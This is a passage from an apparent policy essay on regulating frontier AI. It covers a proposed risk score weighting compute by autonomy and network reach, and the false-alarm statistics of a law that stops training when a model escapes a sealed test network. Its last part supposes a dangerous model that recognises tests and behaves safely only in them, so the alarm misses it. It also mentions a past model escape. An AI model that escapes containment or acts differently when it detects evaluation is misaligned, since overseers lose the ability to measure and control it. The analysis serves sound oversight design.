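Here *C* is effective training compute, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems, with the last two on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a model with *C* = 10^26 and *A* = 0.8 runs in a sealed laboratory, where *R* is 0.01. Its score is 8 × 10^23. If the company then connects the model to its main network and *R* rises to 0.5, the score rises 50-fold to 4 × 10^25. The two cases would be identical under a threshold based on training compute alone, which was part of Newsom's complaint about SB 1047. Mehta also sets a minimum value of *R* for highly capable models so that a sealed model never counts as harmless, which is wise given the escape in September.

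Two other measures adjust the restrictions. One counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and those with fuller access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, an hour with access to the model's internal workings counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. The other measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. A model with a poor profile would face tighter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment and compulsory audits.

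Most of these restrictions would follow recent averages, because a sharp cut-off tempts companies to stay just below it or to race across it before the rules tighten. However, controls could tighten at once if a test result crossed a danger threshold announced in advance. Mehta usually proposes tighter controls rather than a complete stop, so legislators who wanted a conditional prohibition would have to add one. They would also need a test for when the prohibited work could restart, because Mehta's scheme relaxes some requirements when progress across the industry slows, and slower progress does not show that any particular model is safe.

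Companies could manipulate the scores, as banks did when regulators let them estimate their own risks. Bank regulators responded by requiring a bank's own estimate to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard method. Mehta proposes a similar standard method for AI, along with outside audits and penalties for misreporting. A government could also abuse its role as judge, for example by using safety reports to coerce companies or demand secret access to their models. Mehta would restrict what officials may do with the reports and make the officials' powers expire unless legislators renewed them.

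The proposal is still a design, and nobody has calibrated the measures. The American agencies that Mehta suggests have no power to compel reports or enforce restrictions, so it would begin as a voluntary pilot, which a company could leave when the judge's decision became expensive to follow.

### A false alarm and a missed alarm

Suppose a law requires developers to give each frontier model 100 chances a month to escape from a sealed copy of the company's network. If it escapes five times or more, all training with tools stops automatically. A public laboratory then has 14 days to run 400 new attempts, and training may resume only if the model escapes 12 times or fewer. Legislators consider an escape rate of 2 per cent tolerable, because other safeguards would probably hold, and a rate of 10 per cent dangerous.

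A model with a true rate of 2 per cent will sometimes escape five times by chance. If the attempts are independent, the probability is about 5 per cent in any one month and 47 per cent over a year, so a developer with an acceptable model should expect a false alarm about every other year. The laboratory's larger test would then clear the model about 94 per cent of the time, and the developer would lose two weeks. Rivals' time horizons would grow by about a tenth in those two weeks, at METR's estimated rate of progress. This would set the developer back, but a company could survive it.

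Most alarms would be false. Suppose one model in 100 is dangerous, and the alarm goes off for 98 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of acceptable ones. Only about one in six alarms would then be real. Stopping is still the better policy if letting a dangerous model continue is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary pause, and a catastrophe would be far worse than that. A company that has had several false alarms may disagree, which is a good reason for someone else to control the rule.

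Suppose a dangerous model recognises four out of five tests and makes no attempt to escape in those. Its true rate of escape attempts is 10 per cent, but its measured rate is 2 per cent, the same as the acceptable model's. In any given month, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the alarm will miss it. Even when the alarm sounds, the laboratory will probably clear the model. Running 4,000 tests instead of 400 would not help, because the laboratory would only get a more precise estimate of the 2 per cent rate.

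To catch this model, the law would need a second trigger that doesn't depend on formal tests, such as an escape attempt recorded during ordinary work or a report from an employee. A licence that depended on the same kind of test would not help, since the model could pass that too. A fixed limit on training compute or internet access would apply however well the model behaved when it recognised a test, but it would restrict the acceptable model just as much.
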